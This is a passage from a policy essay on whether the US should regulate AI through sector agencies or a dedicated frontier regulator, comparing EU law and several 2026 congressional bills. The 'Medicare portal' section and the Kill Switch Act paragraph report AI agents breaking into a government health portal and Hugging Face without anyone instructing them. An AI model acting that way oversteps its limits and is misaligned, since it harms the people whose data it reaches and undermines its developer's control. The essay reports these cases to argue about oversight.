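The loan example supports half of premise 3, because the EU will soon have three overlapping rights to an explanation. Legislators have found overlaps elsewhere too, most clearly in machinery, where a manufacturer of industrial robots, for example, would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. In the 2026 amendment, the EU moved machinery to "a sectoral approach", the same phrase Obernolte uses. It also told the Commission to identify, by August 2027, other products whose own laws already give equal protection, so that their makers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act.

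This change moves the EU toward the task force's position, but only to a limited extent. The Commission must now write the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery law, and those rules must apply by August 2028. The robot's manufacturer will deal with one law instead of two, but the robot will still need much the same checks. A horizontal law can evidently serve as a template for sector rules, which is useful if each sector regulator would otherwise start from nothing.

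### The trouble with defining AI

The task force's strongest argument against a horizontal law is that no single definition of AI suits every purpose. A narrow definition soon goes out of date, while a broad one covers ordinary software, as critics of the SEC's proposed rule showed with the example of spreadsheets. The EU chose a broad definition, which covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

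In 2025 the Commission published guidance that excluded ordinary spreadsheets from the law's definition of AI, but the boundary is still awkward, especially for lenders. Many credit scores come from logistic regression, a statistical method that banks have used for decades. The guidance excluded some uses of the method, but it isn't obvious whether credit scoring is one of them. If it is, a lender could avoid the high-risk rules by choosing the older technique, and an applicant with an irregular income would be no better off.

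The EU's law mostly avoids the problem of defining AI by listing risky uses instead. A shop's sales forecast may count as AI, but this has little effect because sales forecasting isn't on the list. Legislators could go further and require bias tests for any automated credit score, whatever the technique, so that it wouldn't matter whether logistic regression counts as AI. This is a good approach, but a law built this way begins to look like a set of sector rules passed together. Obernolte could accept many of those rules, but not passing them all at once.

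Lists of uses can cause problems too. The original Act treated AI as high-risk when it was a "safety component" of certain products. By 2026, legislators thought this definition might be too broad, so they excluded AI that only adds convenience or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger someone. A list also does little to regulate general-purpose models, because their developers don't know everything customers will do with them. The EU needed separate rules for those models and gave a new office the job of enforcing them.

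### The British route

The United Kingdom chose to regulate AI through existing regulators in a white paper of March 2023. Ministers set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked bodies such as the Financial Conduct Authority to apply them in their own fields, without any new law. That November they created an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but can't stop a company from releasing one. This arrangement was close to Obernolte's hub-and-spoke model. The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the sector regulators and promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

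## The case for a dedicated AI regulator

Even if the FDA, the SEC and the FAA all did their work well, some risks from AI might fall outside all three agencies' authority. Premise 4 is that no such risk calls for a new agency. People had disputed this premise for years before the task force met.

### From all algorithms to a few models

In 2017 the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued in *An FDA for Algorithms*, published in the *Administrative Law Review*, that lawsuits and prosecutions would cope badly with algorithms that are hard to explain or predict. He proposed a specialist federal agency to sort algorithms by danger. The agency could ask some developers for disclosure and require approval before sale only for the riskiest products.

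Ted Lieu reached a similar view in January 2023. "What we need is a dedicated agency to regulate A.I.", he wrote in the *New York Times*, because an agency can move faster than Congress, employ experts and reverse its own mistakes. He thought Congress could hardly pass a law for every use of AI. He wanted a commission to work out first what the agency should regulate, but Congress never passed his bill to create one. Lieu doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he later signed a report that favoured sector regulators. Perhaps he found it easier to sign because the experts he wanted to consult had never been convened.

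In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and build on existing regulators. Altman has since moved towards her position, telling another Senate committee in 2025 that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before they release a model.

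In September 2023, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in risky ways, such as face recognition. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes their narrower 2025 bill, which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, compulsory for developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power. In December 2024, the month of the task force's report, a group of senators introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

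The proposals have therefore narrowed from an agency for algorithms in general to an office that would oversee a few companies. Obernolte's criticism of "universal licensing" applies less to the narrower proposals.

### A model without a sector

An AI developer can spend months training a general-purpose model and testing it internally before any customer uses it. If the model can help someone make a pathogen, or can escape its developer's control, it is already dangerous during those months. The EU's AI Office has rules to enforce at that stage, but no American sector regulator does.

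American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* recounts how the White House, worried about cyberattacks, used export-control law to make Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic then cut off all users rather than risk breaking the order. Export controls therefore give the government some power over developers, but it is crude. Congress wrote them to keep technology out of foreign hands, and they provide no standard for whether a model is safe to release at home.

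The usual objection to a regulator at this stage is that it would shut out small firms. Start-ups often can't afford the lawyers needed to get a licence, so licensing protects large companies from competition. Many people suspected this when Sam Altman asked for a regulator.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses high thresholds to exempt small companies from its main duties. Those duties apply only to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, has taken in over $50 million in revenue in the past three years, and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who served on the task force and co-sponsored the bill, said it covered only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte,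 Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

High thresholds have a drawback, though. Under the July text, the official in charge could raise them but not lower them. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the official would have to ask Congress to lower the thresholds.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

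Suppose the agent had broken into a portal of the American Medicare programme instead. Several federal bodies have some connection with such a case:

- The FDA regulates medical devices, and a general agent that nobody offers for diagnosis or treatment isn't one.
- The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the programme, can secure its own portal and set terms for its contractors. It has no authority over a company whose software turns up uninvited.
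- The health department enforces medical privacy law against insurers, hospitals and the firms that handle records for them. An AI developer without such a contract falls outside it.
- The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive conduct in most industries, so it comes closest. But it usually acts after the harm, and has no general power to make a developer test an agent before using it.
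- Federal prosecutors can charge people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. That is hard to prove if no person meant the agent to do it.

So no sector regulator would have had power over OpenAI beforehand. A few states had begun to fill the gap. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on safety plans, transparency and incident reports, though only California's was in force that June. An offence that no user ordered looks like a new problem by the task force's test.

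A defender of the task force can still argue that the harm was small, that whoever runs a portal should keep out intruders of every kind, and that Congress could give the missing power to an existing department. Lieu now proposes something like the last of these. In July 2026, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, without being told to. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it judged capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. It would also require incident reports and the preservation of evidence so that "we actually learn from failures", Lieu's office said.

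This defence weakens the case for a new agency but not for a new power. Homeland Security would need staff who could tell a dangerous model from a merely faulty one, and an office of such staff would do much the same job as a new regulator.

As an argument for a new regulator, the Medicare breach supports a duty to report much better than it supports a power to block. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis of the bill, notes that companies would have 72 hours to report one. If the breach counted, the US government might have known within days of OpenAI finding out, although someone there would still have had to tell the Australian government. But the bill reserves emergency orders for an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that a single incident will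 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A minor breach falls far below that threshold.

Even a duty to report needs a workable definition. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points to a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

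### Who should employ the experts

Supporters of a dedicated regulator want to pool the few people who know how to test an advanced model. The task force had the same aim when it proposed the shared repository. The two sides disagree about whether the body that employs these experts should also have power over companies.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the hub in Obernolte's hub-and-spoke plan, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Obernolte wants it to supply a "regulatory toolbox", MeriTalk reported. CAISI might, for example, develop a way to measure how often a model gives confident but wrong answers when a patient describes symptoms vaguely. The FDA would set the highest error rate it could accept in a medical product and refuse products that exceeded it. The SEC could adapt the method for investment advice. CAISI itself would not refuse products,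 and it would need developers' permission to examine their models.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points out that the FDA learns a great deal because it can keep a drug off the market. Companies run expensive trials because they can't sell the drug without them. An evaluator that can't keep a product off the market is weaker because it depends on what companies choose to share.

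The comparison with drugs also supports the other side. A trial can show whether a drug works for its stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and it isn't clear what evidence would show that it was effective, or safe enough, for all of them. The FDA's experience with AI devices also shows that a company can pass a premarket review with thin evidence if the legal standard allows it.

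The Institute for Security and Technology examined a plan, short of a dedicated regulator, under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but couldn't block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The rule would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to evaluate their models on time, so Congress could weaken it by cutting CAISI's budget.

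Pooling experts in one regulator also makes capture easier. Capture happens when an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. The FAA's reliance on Boeing shows that sector regulators can be captured too, but a frontier AI regulator would be more exposed than most. It would oversee a handful of very rich companies, which also employ most of the people qualified to work for it.

Those companies already try to shape the law. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the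 draft. A company could lobby the FDA in the same way, but it would have to repeat the effort at every other agency.

A single body's mistakes can also affect every developer. If the only official test for hacking ability misses a technique, a dangerous model from any developer can pass it. Obernolte's plan shares this problem, because all his sector regulators would use the same toolbox. They could at least add their own tests, but they could do that just as well if CAISI had powers over developers.

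### How Obernolte's position changed

Obernolte has long wanted to pair CAISI with preemption. He warned in 2025 that without a federal law the country would have "50 different standards" for trustworthy AI, Nextgov reported. That summer House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed. Obernolte later told the Incompas Policy Summit, a telecommunications industry conference, that the moratorium was a "messaging amendment" and that he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, MeriTalk reported. He said he didn't want to exclude the states altogether, but the federal government had to "go first and define where the lanes are". He planned to write CAISI into statute in the same package, so that a later administration couldn't simply abolish it.

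The bill closest to the task force's report is the American Leadership in AI Act, an omnibus that Reps. Obernolte and Lieu introduced in April 2026. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) lists voluntary standards, evaluation tools, research funding, whistleblower protection and tougher penalties for AI-enabled fraud, but no new regulator.

Five weeks later Obernolte went further, publishing a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with a different Democrat, Lori Trahan. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and required large developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). CAISI would have kept its voluntary standards, but it would have gone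 beyond providing tools by licensing the private auditors who checked the largest companies.

LawAI, a legal research group, saw a bargain in which Obernolte accepted real duties for developers in return for preemption. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reported that Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In June, the House Science Committee (2026) prepared its own text for a similarly named centre inside NIST.

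The FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. Each large developer would have to publish a plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. Licensed "independent verification organizations" would also assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk.

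At the launch of the task force's report, Obernolte told reporters, "In America, we believe in regulating outcomes, not tools" (DLA Piper, *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework*, 2024). Nineteen months later, he introduced a bill that regulates the companies that build AI before any harm has occurred. An official who can write binding rules for AI developers is a dedicated AI regulator, even if the office has another name.

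If sector regulators could handle every serious risk, the bill would be unnecessary, so Obernolte, its chief sponsor, seems to have given up premise 4, at least for catastrophic risks. He could fairly answer that the new office differs from the "brand new bureaucracy" he attacked in 2024, because it would sit in an existing department and license auditors instead of models.

The bill relies on private auditors because they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued for the June draft. But auditors also need to be independent. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. The bill would provide some protection against a repeat by barring auditors and developers from holding financial interests in each other and having the GAO report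 every year on whether the auditors remained independent. But the public office that would implement the bill may be too small. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that it would lack the means to do its job.

### Three bills for one department

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed two rivals to the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan had revised the act itself. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government stop dangerous models.

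| Bill | Developers it covers | What the government could block | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Those above the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, even if only the developer uses them | July version in House committees; revised version since |
| MONITOR Act | Those that build the most advanced models | The release of an advanced model without prior approval | Announced on 3 December |
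| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and increases in capability beyond a set pace | Discussion draft of 2 December |

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, comes closest to the licensing that Altman once requested. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had already called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies." The SAFE AI Act would similarly place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties without instructions to do so. That would directly cover something like the Medicare breach, although most of the measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

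Two of the SAFE AI Act's three sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, sat on the task force. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Evidently a member could support the task force's sectoral principle and still want a regulator for frontier developers.

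None of the three bills would replace sectoral regulation. The FRONTIER Act tells the under secretary to write rules on safety plans, auditors, reports and the thresholds for coverage. The under secretary would have no authority over which tumour-finding software hospitals may buy or how a broker treats its customers. A biased credit model would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, however many people were refused credit because of it. The other two bills also focus on frontier development, which leaves the everyday use of AI in medicine, finance and aviation to the agencies that already regulate it.

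Some duplication is still possible, since a hospital company that built its own frontier model could answer to both the FDA and the Commerce Department. But there would be little waste, because the FDA would check whether the product diagnosed patients correctly, while Commerce would check whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

The bills differ more on whether they would override state laws. According to BillTrack50, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would block new state laws on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, but not those on consumer or child protection. Transformer found that neither Trahan's revision nor the other two bills would override stronger state laws. If that holds, Obernolte would lose most of what he had negotiated for.

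Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far more capable than people, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

### The White House and the votes

The Trump administration opposes a new regulator. In a legislative framework sent to Congress in March 2026, it advised against any new federal rule-making body for AI and preferred existing regulators, which is very close to the task force's position. In June the president signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* interprets the order as a way to govern AI through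 existing security agencies without creating a regulatory regime. Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His administration's order to Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that opposition, since few regulators could have taken more drastic action.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders that week for a vote on their bill. Obernolte has said that anything substantive will need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties. None of the three Commerce Department bills had become law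 by 4 December, so a developer whose agent broke into a government portal would still have no dedicated federal regulator.
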